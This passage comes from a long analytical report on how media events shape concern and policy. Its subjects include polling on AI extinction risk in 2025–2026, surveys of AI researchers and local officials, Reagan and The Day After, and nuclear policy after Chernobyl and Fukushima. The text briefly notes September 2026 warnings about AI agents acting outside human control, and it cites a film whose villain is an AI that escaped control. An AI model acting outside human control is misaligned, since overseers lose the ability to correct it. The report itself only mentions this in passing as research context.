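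The closest repeated question is from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), which asked Americans in April 2025 and March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44 to 55 per cent, but the share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 per cent, so some of the increase may have come from people making up their minds. The statement is unlikely to be the main cause, since the polls were 11 months apart and the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose even more, from 56 to 70 per cent.

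In a YouGov survey that ended on 1 March 2026, 41 per cent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. This figure and the 43 per cent of June 2025 do not show whether concern fell after the superintelligence statement, because only the earlier question mentioned AI.

YouGov's newest results on AI, published around September 2026, show a political divide that did not exist in 2023. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 per cent. If liberals were a quarter of the population, their change alone would raise the national figure by

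0.25 × (61 − 42) = 4.75 points

Both groups could read the same warnings, so exposure to the news cannot easily explain why only one became more concerned. People may have adopted the views of politicians they trust, and President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction. However, the figures cover only two points in time, so they do not show when the groups diverged.

### The warnings of September 2026

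On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. SmarterArticles reports that, around the same time, a senior safety researcher said publicly that AI had a more than one in ten chance of killing everyone within ten years. The BBC, CBS and the *Guardian* covered the story. Altman and Amodei, who had signed the 2023 statement, called for slower development of advanced AI.

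The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll of 2,064 adults that the research firm Public First conducted for *Politico* within days, from 13 to 15 September. Seventeen per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. These add up to 63 per cent, but people who answered "moderate" may have meant something much weaker than those who answered "almost certain".

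About half the respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction were sincere, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. Another poll that month found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These results don't necessarily conflict, since people can distrust executives and still believe them when they criticise their own product.

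That second poll was Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, after widely reported warnings about AI agents acting outside human control. It found that 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned, and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The total of 73 per cent is far above any of YouGov's figures, but Quinnipiac's question is much easier to agree with, since a person who puts the risk at 1 per cent could reasonably be concerned about a potential threat.

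Quinnipiac also asked its question about everyday life both before and after the warnings. In March, 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good, and in September 53 per cent did. The share expecting more good was 34 per cent both times. So the warnings do not seem to have changed how people expected AI to affect their daily lives. They may still have made people more afraid of a catastrophe, just as the 2023 statement could have done without changing answers about daily worry.

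YouGov did report increases in concern. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious in a poll from 18 to 21 September. In Britain, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found growing worry after a week of warnings. Both polls came so soon after the news that they probably measured concern near its peak.

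Views on what to do again depended on the choices offered. When Public First gave people two options, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four, 47 per cent wanted to slow down and 30 per cent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. Many people who choose a pause over carrying on as before would probably prefer something milder.

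Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys from that year, including the long-running Pew series on concern and excitement. All five found more people negative about AI than positive. Gallup's poll let people say that AI did equal amounts of harm and good, and 9 per cent were positive. Quinnipiac's March poll offered no such middle answer, and 34 per cent were positive. In an Ipsos survey that October, 17 per cent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 per cent "extremely good".

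Roser used only surveys of people recruited at random and left out polls of volunteer panels, which anyone can join. In one volunteer poll he cites as a warning, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found 3 per cent when it put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. People who click through a survey carelessly can make a rare belief look common.

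YouGov uses a volunteer panel and Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, so careless answers could have inflated the small percentages in their extinction polls in particular, such as the 9 per cent who expected AI to cause extinction within ten years. Careless answers are less likely to account for the large percentages, since Quinnipiac, which dials random telephone numbers, found the highest level of concern. If the share of careless respondents stays about the same, YouGov's polls can be a fair guide to changes in opinion even when the level is wrong.

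### Believing in a danger and ranking it

Roser interprets Quinnipiac's result to mean that most Americans think AI could threaten human survival. Even if that is right, few of them treat AI as a leading political issue. The best evidence is an American magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026 and reported in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues.

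Twenty-five per cent of voters thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two. That leaves about 2 per cent who thought extinction likely and did. The share naming AI was therefore:

- 2 ÷ 27, or about 7 per cent, among voters who thought extinction likely;
- (6 − 2) ÷ 73, or about 5 per cent, among everyone else.

Because of rounding, the first figure could be from about 4 to 11 per cent. Still, thinking that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made voters only slightly more likely, if at all, to treat AI as a top issue.

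The headline's claim that voters "don't care" overstates the poll result. The poll let voters name only two issues, so someone struggling to pay rent may care about AI and still rank it third. Others may expect extinction in the distant future, or doubt that any politician can prevent it. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives.

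By 2026 a substantial minority, or on some wordings a majority, thought AI might end humanity, but far fewer voters made AI a priority, even when they could name two issues. This is almost the reverse of what researchers found after *The Day After*, when people thought more about nuclear war but their beliefs about it changed little. The Argument's poll ended three months before the September warnings, so it cannot show whether those warnings led voters to rank AI higher.

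## Experts and political leaders

Policymakers can prioritize a danger that few voters rank highly. Officials and scientists see the same news as everyone else, but they also have their own briefings, colleagues and data, so their opinions may not follow the public's. In a handful of studies, researchers questioned officials or experts both before and after a media event. The evidence on presidents and ministers comes mostly from diaries, memoirs and remarks to journalists.

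### Officials and a television investigation

Cook, Tyler and colleagues (1983), in *Media and agenda setting*, used an experiment to study how an NBC programme affected the public, interest-group leaders and government policymakers. The programme investigated fraud in home health care paid for by Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people. It made the issue seem more important to the public and to policymakers, though apparently not to interest-group leaders. Policy also changed, but Cook and colleagues concluded that this resulted from journalists and government staff working together, not from the change in public opinion.

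A report by the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs (1981), *Home Health Care Fraud and Abuse*, describes that collaboration from the government's side. In March 1981 Senate investigators met the Better Government Association, a private watchdog in Chicago that had been investigating the industry for about seven months. The association had worked with NBC, which filmed a home health operator in a Las Vegas hotel room explaining to an undercover investigator how to defraud the programme. The Senate staff then obtained bank records and the agencies' accounts, and held hearings on 13 and 14 May. Their inquiry had begun before NBC's broadcast aired.

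Congress had also held more than a dozen hearings on home health care since 1975 and had passed a law against Medicare fraud in 1977, so some further action was likely even without NBC. The journalists probably affected which companies the senators investigated, and when.

The same group of researchers repeated the exercise with other investigations. Leff, Protess and Brooks (1986), in *Crusading journalism*, studied a five-part television series on police brutality in Chicago, and Protess, Cook and colleagues (1987), in *The impact of investigative reporting on public opinion and policymaking*, studied reports on toxic waste:

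| Investigation | Public | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|
| Home health care fraud | Thought the issue more important | Thought the issue more important |
| Police brutality | Changed their answers about it | No significant change in opinion; learned a little |
| Toxic waste | Little change | Changed their attitudes |

Public opinion and officials' views changed together in only one of the three cases. The researchers later published six such cases in a book, *The Journalism of Outrage*. According to Kramer's review, *Looking at the impact of investigative journalism*, they found no consistent relationship between changes in opinion and changes in policy. In some cases policy changed without public pressure, and in others it stayed the same despite public anger.

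These studies have the best designs available for comparing officials with the public, because the journalists told the researchers in advance what they would publish. But an exposé of fraud gives officials names, documents and a problem that an existing agency can fix. *The Day After* gave them nothing comparable, so journalists' contact with officials probably matters less for films about nuclear war than it did for home health care.

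Interviews with policymakers suggest a smaller role for the media. An influential 1984 study by the political scientist John Kingdon, described in Blidook's (2003) master's thesis *Impacting Public Policy*, found that the media had little direct effect on policymakers. Kingdon relied on policymakers' own accounts, and Blidook points out that people may not notice influence that reaches them indirectly, through voters or colleagues. Much of the research that does find an effect concerns which issues politicians take up, and Van Aelst (2014) cautions in *Media, Political Agendas and Public Policy* that it reveals less about how they understand those issues.

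### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The closest equivalent for AI is a survey of elected officials in American counties, towns and townships. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) questioned 524 officials in spring 2022 and a new sample of 504 in May and June 2023:

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI: all officials | 56% | 74% |
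| The government should regulate AI: Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| The government should regulate AI: Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Support for regulation rose by 18 points overall, about six times the standard error of the change. A shift in the mix of parties cannot explain the rise, because the second sample had slightly more Republicans, who were less likely to favour regulation. The increase looks much larger among Republicans than among Democrats, but Hatz and colleagues did not find the difference statistically significant.

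Officials' views did not change significantly on more specific questions, which covered AI's likely effects between 2025 and 2050, such as on jobs and surveillance, and particular policies, such as a tax on robots. However, support for several policies could have risen substantially without the survey detecting it. To keep the questionnaire short, Hatz and colleagues showed each official only five of the 15 policies. This left about 170 answers per policy in each year, so support for a policy would have to change by about 15 points for the survey to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Hatz and colleagues also corrected for the many questions they tested, which makes changes even harder to detect. The results therefore do not establish that ChatGPT made officials want regulation in general without changing their views on specific questions.

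The second round of the survey began after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the letter calling for a pause. The extinction statement appeared while the round was under way. As with Pew's polls of the public, the survey cannot separate the effects of these events, and Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences.

The officials were also mostly thinking about what someone else should do. Fifty-seven per cent thought their own local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and about half did not feel well enough informed to make them. Supporting regulation therefore committed them to little. Their support may still matter, since city policies sometimes influence state law, as Seattle's AI guidelines did in Washington State.

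### What AI researchers expected

The largest surveys of AI researchers also fell on either side of ChatGPT's release. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned people who had published at leading AI conferences, 738 of them in summer 2022 and 2,778 in autumn 2023. They reported the second survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecasts were as follows:

| Forecast | 2022 | 2023 |
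|---|---|---|
| Year by which machines are as likely as not to outperform humans at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year by which all human occupations are as likely as not to be fully automatable | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% | 5% |

The first date moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. It had barely changed in the previous six years, as a similar survey in 2016 had put it at 2061. Something between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023 seems to have changed researchers' forecasts abruptly.

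ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the obvious possible causes of the shift in experts' views, but the publicity around them may have had little to do with it. Specialists treat a new system mainly as evidence about what AI can do. Researchers could test the models, compare them with earlier ones and conclude that progress was faster than they had thought. It is similarly hard to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the accident itself in the polls taken after Chernobyl.

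There is little reason to trust the specific dates. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, yet the two forecasts from 2023 are 69 years apart. Different researchers answered the two questions, and the wording evidently made a large difference. However, both dates moved earlier, and that shift is better evidence that researchers' outlook changed than either date is of when the machines will arrive.

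The median estimate of extinction risk stayed at 5 per cent. This can be consistent with the earlier dates because the question had no deadline. Someone who expects the same future sooner has no reason to think it more dangerous, unless they also think there will be too little time to prepare.

A median can also hide change, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Suppose that 40 per cent of researchers answer below 5 per cent, 25 per cent answer exactly 5, and 35 per cent answer above it. If a tenth of all researchers move from the lowest group to the highest, the shares become 30, 25 and 45 per cent, but the median is still 5. The average is more sensitive to such changes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an average of 16.2 per cent for 2023, from 1,321 answers, so a minority of researchers must have given very high estimates. Depending on the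 question, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more.

These results do not suggest that the extinction statement persuaded many researchers, although it had appeared only a few months before the second survey. Changes of mind among experts did help to produce the statement. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed it, had told the *New York Times* at the start of May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but that the technology's progress had changed his mind.

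Newer surveys show how much specialists disagree but do not measure how their views have changed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. More than three-quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as money or computing power. The experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned.

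That could mean that learning the arguments makes experts more worried. It could equally mean that already worried experts choose to read about safety, which would be selective exposure again. Respondents answered the survey only once, so the results are compatible with both explanations.

In a 2024 Pew survey of 1,013 American AI experts, 15 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51 per cent of the public that year. Many of the experts earn their living from AI and know its uses well, and either could explain the gap. Whatever the reason, the public's unease after 2023 did not simply reflect the average expert's opinion.

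### Reagan and The Day After

The best-known claim that a film changed a leader's mind is about Ronald Reagan. ABC sent the White House a copy of *The Day After*, and Reagan watched it at Camp David on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before the broadcast.

Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day calls the film "very effective" and says it "left me greatly depressed". This is unusually good evidence of an emotional reaction, because Reagan recorded it at once and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Reagan did not know whether the film would help the antinuclear movement. He also wrote that the United States must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". A freeze campaigner and a supporter of new missiles could both have agreed with those aims, so the entry is not evidence that the film changed Reagan's policy.

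Reagan mentioned the film again in his diary on 18 November, in the only other entry about it, according to Gizmodo. He called it "'anti-nuke' propaganda" and wrote that Shultz would go on television to argue that it showed "why we must keep on doing what we're doing". The film's clearest documented effect on the government was therefore on the government's own publicity.

In the same entry, Reagan wrote that he and Shultz had discussed setting up a small group of experts to help open channels to the Soviet Union. He thought the Soviet leaders were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them. He also wrote that he had received "a most sobering" briefing on the American plan for nuclear war. He had asked for that briefing in October 1981, so it was not a response to the film.

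On 16 January 1984, less than a year after calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire", Reagan gave a gentler speech about the country. He ended it by imagining what a Soviet couple called Ivan and Anya would talk about if they met an American couple. On 8 December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

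Craig (2023), who wrote a book about the making of the film, argues in an article for MilitaryHistoryNow.com that the events of autumn 1983, including the film, "led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". The political scientist Beth Fischer had made the scholarly version of this argument in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997). According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, Fischer thought that several events, including the film and the shooting down of the Korean airliner, had made Reagan realise a confrontation could get out of control. The rival view is that Reagan remained a hardliner and accepted concessions when Gorbachev offered them.

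The order of events helps in judging these claims:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan proposes that both sides give up all their intermediate-range missiles |
| April 1982 | Reagan says in a radio address that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought |
| March 1983 | Reagan announces research on missile defence, hoping to make nuclear weapons obsolete |
| 1 September 1983 | A Soviet fighter shoots down the Korean airliner |
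| 10 October 1983 | Reagan watches *The Day After* |
| 7–11 November 1983 | NATO holds Able Archer, an exercise that rehearses the use of nuclear weapons |
| 20 November 1983 | ABC broadcasts the film |
| 23 November 1983 | Soviet negotiators walk out of the missile talks as American missiles arrive in Europe |
| 16 January 1984 | Reagan gives the conciliatory speech |
| March 1985 | Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
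| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty |

Reagan disliked nuclear weapons before the film. Craig himself calls him a nuclear abolitionist whose staff kept his view quiet. In March 1982, Reagan had watched a military exercise in which dots marking Soviet nuclear strikes spread across a map of the United States. If the film affected him, it strengthened a fear he already had. It is hard to say how much the film added, because the war-plan briefing came only five weeks later and dealt with real weapons.

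The shooting down of the airliner could have pushed Reagan in either direction. It made him angrier with the Soviet government, but it also showed that a frightened military could kill hundreds of people by mistake. The Able Archer exercise alarmed some Soviet officials, who put part of their forces on alert. Historians disagree about how close this came to war, and it is unclear how much Reagan knew about the Soviet reaction by January. But a week after the exercise ended, he wrote in his diary about Soviet fears of an attack, and he connected the idea of reassuring Moscow with those fears, not with the film.

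Reagan need not have changed his views to give the January speech. He had said for years that the United States should rebuild its forces before negotiating, and by 1984 much of the rebuilding was done. An election was also due in November. He might have changed his tone that winter even without the autumn's events, although a sense of danger may well have made the speech warmer.

The case that *The Day After* influenced Reagan is weakest for the 1987 treaty, which closely resembled the offer he had made in November 1981, almost two years before he saw the film. The Soviet position changed in the meantime. Moscow rejected the offer and later walked out of the talks, but in February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that a missile treaty also limit American missile defence. At most, the film could have made Reagan more willing to agree, and his earlier offer suggests he was willing anyway.

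Later accounts make the connection look closer than Reagan's diary does. Craig quotes Reagan as saying that the events described in the war-plan briefing paralleled those in the film, but that comparison comes from Reagan's 1990 memoir, not from his diary entry for the day of the briefing. A popular story also claims that Reagan sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram after a summit with Gorbachev to say that the film had played a part. Meyer said in 2010 that the telegram was a myth.

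### Three more films and a novel

The strongest of the other stories also involves Reagan, who watched *WarGames* in June 1983. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan reports in *Dark Territory* (2016) that Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey came back a week later and said the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. A review followed, and in September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

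Here the film led to a specific question, the question to an inquiry, and the inquiry to a policy on the same subject. Blidook's thesis also suggests why a film might have more effect in such a case. Policymakers may take information straight from the media on technical subjects that voters do not follow. A president could also order a review of computer security without having to persuade the public.

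But specialists had been working on computer security long before the film. The computer scientist Willis Ware had warned about the problem in 1967, and the National Security Agency had opened a centre for computer security in 1981. In the summer of 1983, a group of young people from Milwaukee was caught breaking into computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Some directive would probably have come within a few years, but the film may have brought it forward and made it a presidential matter.

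Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997) describes an attack on New York with a genetically engineered virus. According to *New York Times* reporters who later wrote the book *Germs* (2001), President Bill Clinton read the novel, asked officials whether its plot was plausible and recommended it to others. In April 1998 Clinton met scientists to discuss biological terrorism, and that June the White House asked Congress for almost $300 million more to prepare for it.

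The reporters had spoken to many of the people involved, so there is little reason to doubt Clinton's interest in the book. The novel may have made him push harder, but he had already been dealing with the threat of chemical and biological attacks for three years. In 1995, a Japanese sect released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground, Iraq admitted to having made biological weapons, and Clinton issued a directive on terrorism that summer. In 1996, Congress paid for cities to train for chemical and biological attacks. Clinton's work on these problems would also have made him more likely to pick up a thriller about them.

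Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary for the first 15 months of the COVID-19 pandemic, said in a February 2021 radio interview that the film *Contagion* had influenced his vaccine planning. He said he had learned from it that the greatest strain would come after scientists had developed a vaccine, when people argued over who should get it first. He said this was one reason he insisted on enough doses for every adult and asked early for advice on the order of priority. A former adviser told Sky News that Hancock had kept referring to the film.

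Ministers benefit from stories that show their foresight, and Hancock told this story when the vaccination programme was going well. Two doses each for about 53 million adults comes to 106 million, but by that month the government had ordered about 400 million doses from seven developers. It had spread its orders because nobody knew in 2020 which vaccines would work, and this explains the size of the orders better than *Contagion* does. The United States, Canada and the European Union also ordered far more than they needed. Britain already had a standing committee to advise on who should be vaccinated first, and in April 2020 the government set up a taskforce to buy the vaccines. *Contagion* may have made Hancock more insistent, but a health secretary who had never seen it would have received much the same advice.

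The claim about President Joe Biden is the weakest. When Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, the Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is an AI that has escaped human control. The AP's source was deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, who had watched it too. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film would have given him plenty of reasons to worry.

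Even taken literally, that remark implies that Biden was already worried before the film. He had joined a White House meeting with the heads of AI companies in May and met AI experts in June, before the film opened on 12 July. On 21 July the White House announced that it was preparing an executive order, which would almost certainly have appeared without the film. At most, the film could have affected a few of the order's details or how much attention Biden gave it, and Reed did not claim that it did either.

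### The films that left no story

People tell stories about a leader watching a film when a decision followed. If a president watches a film about an epidemic and does nothing, journalists have nothing to report. These accounts therefore include only apparent successes, however rare real ones may be. Better evidence about any one account would not solve this problem.

Coincidence alone could produce several cases in which a film seemed to change policy. Reagan watched more than 300 films as president. If none of them affected policy, but one in 30 happened to deal with a subject on which the government acted within the next 15 months (the time between *WarGames* and the computer-security directive), ten films would seem to have changed policy. A historian of the administration could find those ten and would have no reason to count the other 290.

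Leaders also choose what to watch and what to mention. A president who is already anxious about computers or germs is more likely to ask for a film on the subject, remember it and bring it up in a meeting. An aide may cite a well-known scene because it is a convenient way to explain a decision made for duller reasons. Film-makers and authors benefit from such stories too. When a leader names a film, it may therefore get the credit for the influence of everything else the leader read and heard. Kingdon's interviews have the opposite problem, since officials may have overlooked the media's influence.

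Researchers could get better evidence from the surviving lists of films that several presidents watched and from archives, which hold many of the memoranda that followed. They could take every listed film about a technological danger, including the forgotten ones, and check whether the government acted on that danger sooner or more often than on similar dangers that the president had not seen on screen. No one appears to have made this comparison, which would still be biased because leaders choose their own films, but would at least include films that did not lead to action.

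## Laws and programmes after the events

Laws are better documented than private film viewings because earlier plans, drafts and votes survive. After a reactor accident, many governments also receive the same news and some do nothing, so their responses can be compared.

To show that a rise in concern changed a policy, a researcher needs more evidence than a law passed after an event. The decision should differ from what the government had been planning. Someone who shaped it should have been responding to the concern, such as a minister afraid of losing an election or a party that rewrote a bill. Governments that faced less concern, or none, should have chosen differently.

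Officials often cite an event when they announce a decision. This shows how they justified the decision, but not whether the event caused it, since a government that already wanted to close its reactors would have cited Chernobyl too. Officials may also prefer to talk about safety when they are acting out of fear of the voters.

### Focusing events and policy windows

John Kingdon, whose interviews suggested that the media had little direct effect on policymakers, also coined the term "focusing event". *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises his theory that problems, proposed solutions and politics usually develop separately. Politics here includes which party governs and the "national mood", meaning what elected officials believe the public wants. A policy window is a short period when the three come together and people who have long promoted a solution can present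 it as the answer to a problem that officials now want to solve. An accident can draw attention to the problem, but action also requires a solution and enough votes.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and made the idea of a focusing event narrower and easier to test. Birkland defines a "potential focusing event" as one that is sudden, relatively rare, and either harmful or a sign of possible future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether one will affect the political agenda.

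Chernobyl and Fukushima fit this definition. ChatGPT fits poorly, because its release injured nobody and the public heard of it over several months. Kingdon's looser definition also covers powerful symbols and a policymaker's personal experience, so it could include a film or a public statement. DeLeo and colleagues describe another way that problems, often epidemics, reach the agenda. Statistics such as case counts accumulate gradually, and if they rise fast enough, they can have much the same effect as a disaster. The release of increasingly capable AI models is more like this gradual accumulation than like an explosion.

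The theory predicts that many disasters will attract attention but far fewer will change policy. Research that DeLeo and colleagues cite suggests that single events seldom create an opportunity for policy change, but repeated experience of a problem can. School shootings in the United States receive enormous attention but rarely lead to new laws, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, by contrast, ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Even a new law does not prove that a government has learned anything, since many such laws only increase funding for existing programmes.

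This theory is easy to apply after the fact because one can infer whether the window was open from whether a law passed. A real test would require recording in advance which solutions were ready and which parties wanted them. Comparing countries after the same accident comes closest to such a test.

### Italy, France and Sweden after Chernobyl

In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, Italians voted by large majorities against nuclear power in a referendum. The three nuclear questions concerned the choice of sites, payments to host communities and nuclear projects abroad, and none was directly about closing the country's reactors. Politicians nevertheless treated the result as a rejection of the technology, and Italy shut all four of its plants.

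France kept its nuclear programme. Opposition there had risen by only 12 points after the accident, so the contrast with Italy is consistent with policy following opinion. But nuclear power supplied only a few per cent of Italy's electricity and about two-thirds of France's, which made giving up nuclear power far cheaper for Italy. Italian citizens could also force a referendum by collecting signatures, which French citizens could not do. Because the two countries differed in all these ways, we cannot tell from comparing them which difference mattered.

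In Sweden, Chernobyl had a smaller effect on nuclear policy than Three Mile Island, although it was the more serious accident. After Three Mile Island, which left no fallout in Europe, Sweden held a referendum, and parliament then decided to close all reactors by 2010. After Chernobyl, which contaminated parts of Sweden, the government did not immediately decide to speed up the closures, despite intense public pressure. It later said closures would begin in 1995, but dropped that date in 1991.

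The political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt concluded that Sweden would not have held the referendum without Three Mile Island, but that party leaders called it mainly to serve their short-term interests. A general election was due within six months of the accident, and a referendum postponed the argument until after the election. By 1986 Sweden already had a phase-out date, so its leaders could respond to public alarm by pointing to the existing policy.

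Concern did affect how Swedes voted. *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic, 2023) compared radioactive caesium on the ground with local election results. After adjusting for views on nuclear power before the accident, it found that people in areas with more fallout were more likely to vote for the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. Opposition to nuclear energy had risen most among residents who followed local media closely. This is unusually good evidence that an accident and the news about it changed votes. The Green Party's entry into parliament also shows that a new party can win seats without bringing its main policy forward.

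### Germany and Britain after Fukushima

Germany's reaction to Fukushima is the best-known case of an accident changing a policy. In 2000, a government of Social Democrats and Greens had agreed with the power companies to close every reactor by the early 2020s. Angela Merkel's Conservative-Liberal government overturned the agreement in the autumn of 2010 and extended the operating lives of the 17 reactors by a total of 196 years, an average of about eleven and a half years each.

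The earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011. By 14 March Merkel had suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. The German broadcaster DW quotes her as citing the "unimaginable catastrophe" in Japan. That summer parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022.

The electricity market provides evidence that the accident caused the policy reversal. *Fukushima and German Energy Policy 2005* (Growitsch and Höffler, 2019) describes how the price of electricity for later delivery jumped when the government announced the shutdown, and stayed higher. Traders had money at stake and good information, so a planned reversal would already have affected prices. The jump suggests that they had not expected one in February 2011.

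Growitsch and Höffler also argue that the new policy essentially restored the schedule of 2000. The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Compared with the plans of early 2011, Fukushima shortened the operation of Germany's reactors by about a decade each. Compared with the plans of 2009, it changed little except that several reactors closed immediately. *The politics of phase-out* (Schreurs, 2012) likewise traces the decision to earlier support for renewable energy.

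Public opinion had not changed much either. The share of Germans who wanted to abandon nuclear power completely rose from 62 to 71 per cent after the accident. Merkel had earlier extended the reactors' lives against majority opinion (University of Texas at Austin, 2014). Her government ignored that majority for months but gave in to it within three days of the accident, so the number of opponents cannot be the whole explanation.

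An upcoming state election probably contributed to the concession. Baden-Württemberg, a conservative state, was to vote on 27 March, and Growitsch and Höffler think the government expected antinuclear feeling to revive before then. Merkel's ally there still lost, and the state got the country's first Green premier. If this account is right, the government acted days before the vote because of how it expected voters to react.

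A student thesis, *Germany and the nuclear energy issue post-Fukushima*, applies Kingdon's theory to both accidents, using newspaper articles and interviews with experts. It concludes that in 1986 West Germany lacked a credible alternative to nuclear power and a politician ready to push for a phase-out. By 2011, it argues, Germany had both, in renewable energy and Merkel, as well as a fresh controversy over extending reactor lifetimes. The explanation is persuasive, but the author already knew both outcomes when judging whether conditions had been favourable.

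The British government, by contrast, went ahead with plans for new reactors after commissioning a safety review. The review interpreted the accident as a singular event, made worse by inadequate safety standards and extremely unlikely in northern Europe. *Climate policies after Fukushima* (Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka, 2013) reports that nuclear power supplied 21 per cent of Britain's electricity in 2009 and 27 per cent of Germany's. Britain also produced far more of its own energy, so a greater need for nuclear power does not explain why Britain, unlike Germany, kept it.

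News coverage may be part of the explanation. Latré and colleagues cite research showing that a larger share of German than British articles about Fukushima dealt with the accident's domestic implications. Germany already had a dispute over nuclear power for newspapers to report, and an election was approaching. British opponents of nuclear power also had few powerful allies, because the Liberal Democrats, who opposed new reactors, had joined the government in 2010 on terms that let planning for them continue.

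Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, which compared 12 democracies. They found that policy was more likely to change when protest was intense, in line with public opinion and backed by major political allies. They present this as a hypothesis for future research, which is appropriate for so few countries.

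Italy's government had been planning a return to nuclear power, and opponents had already secured a referendum before the Fukushima accident. In June 2011 about 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan. Italian referendums are valid only if half the electorate takes part, and every one since 1997 had failed that test. Fukushima probably affected turnout more than how people voted, but the ballot also included questions about water companies and the prosecution of ministers, which brought out opponents of the prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi.

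Most governments' positions were closer to Britain's than to Germany's. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) found that safety requirements became stricter around the world while national policies diverged. According to NucNet's *Nuclear Politics*, most countries that had or planned nuclear power remained interested in it.

### Accidents, demand and cost

Comparing a few countries cannot rule out other reasons for the decline of nuclear construction. The best-known statistical attempt is Csereklyei (2014), in *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy*, which covers 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. A longer working paper, *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2013), sets out the method. Its main model is

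log S = constant for the country + b₁ log S(last year) + b₂ log E(last year) + b₃L + b₄T + b₅C

S is the reactor capacity, in megawatts, that a country began building that year, plus one. E is the country's total energy consumption, a measure of demand. L, T and C represent the accidents at Lucens (a Swiss reactor that failed in 1969), Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Each equals 1 in years when its accident was still having an effect, and 0 otherwise.

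| Accident | Estimated effect on log S | With a steady time trend added |
|---|---|---|
| Lucens, 1969 | +0.34 | −0.04 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | −0.82 | −0.54 |

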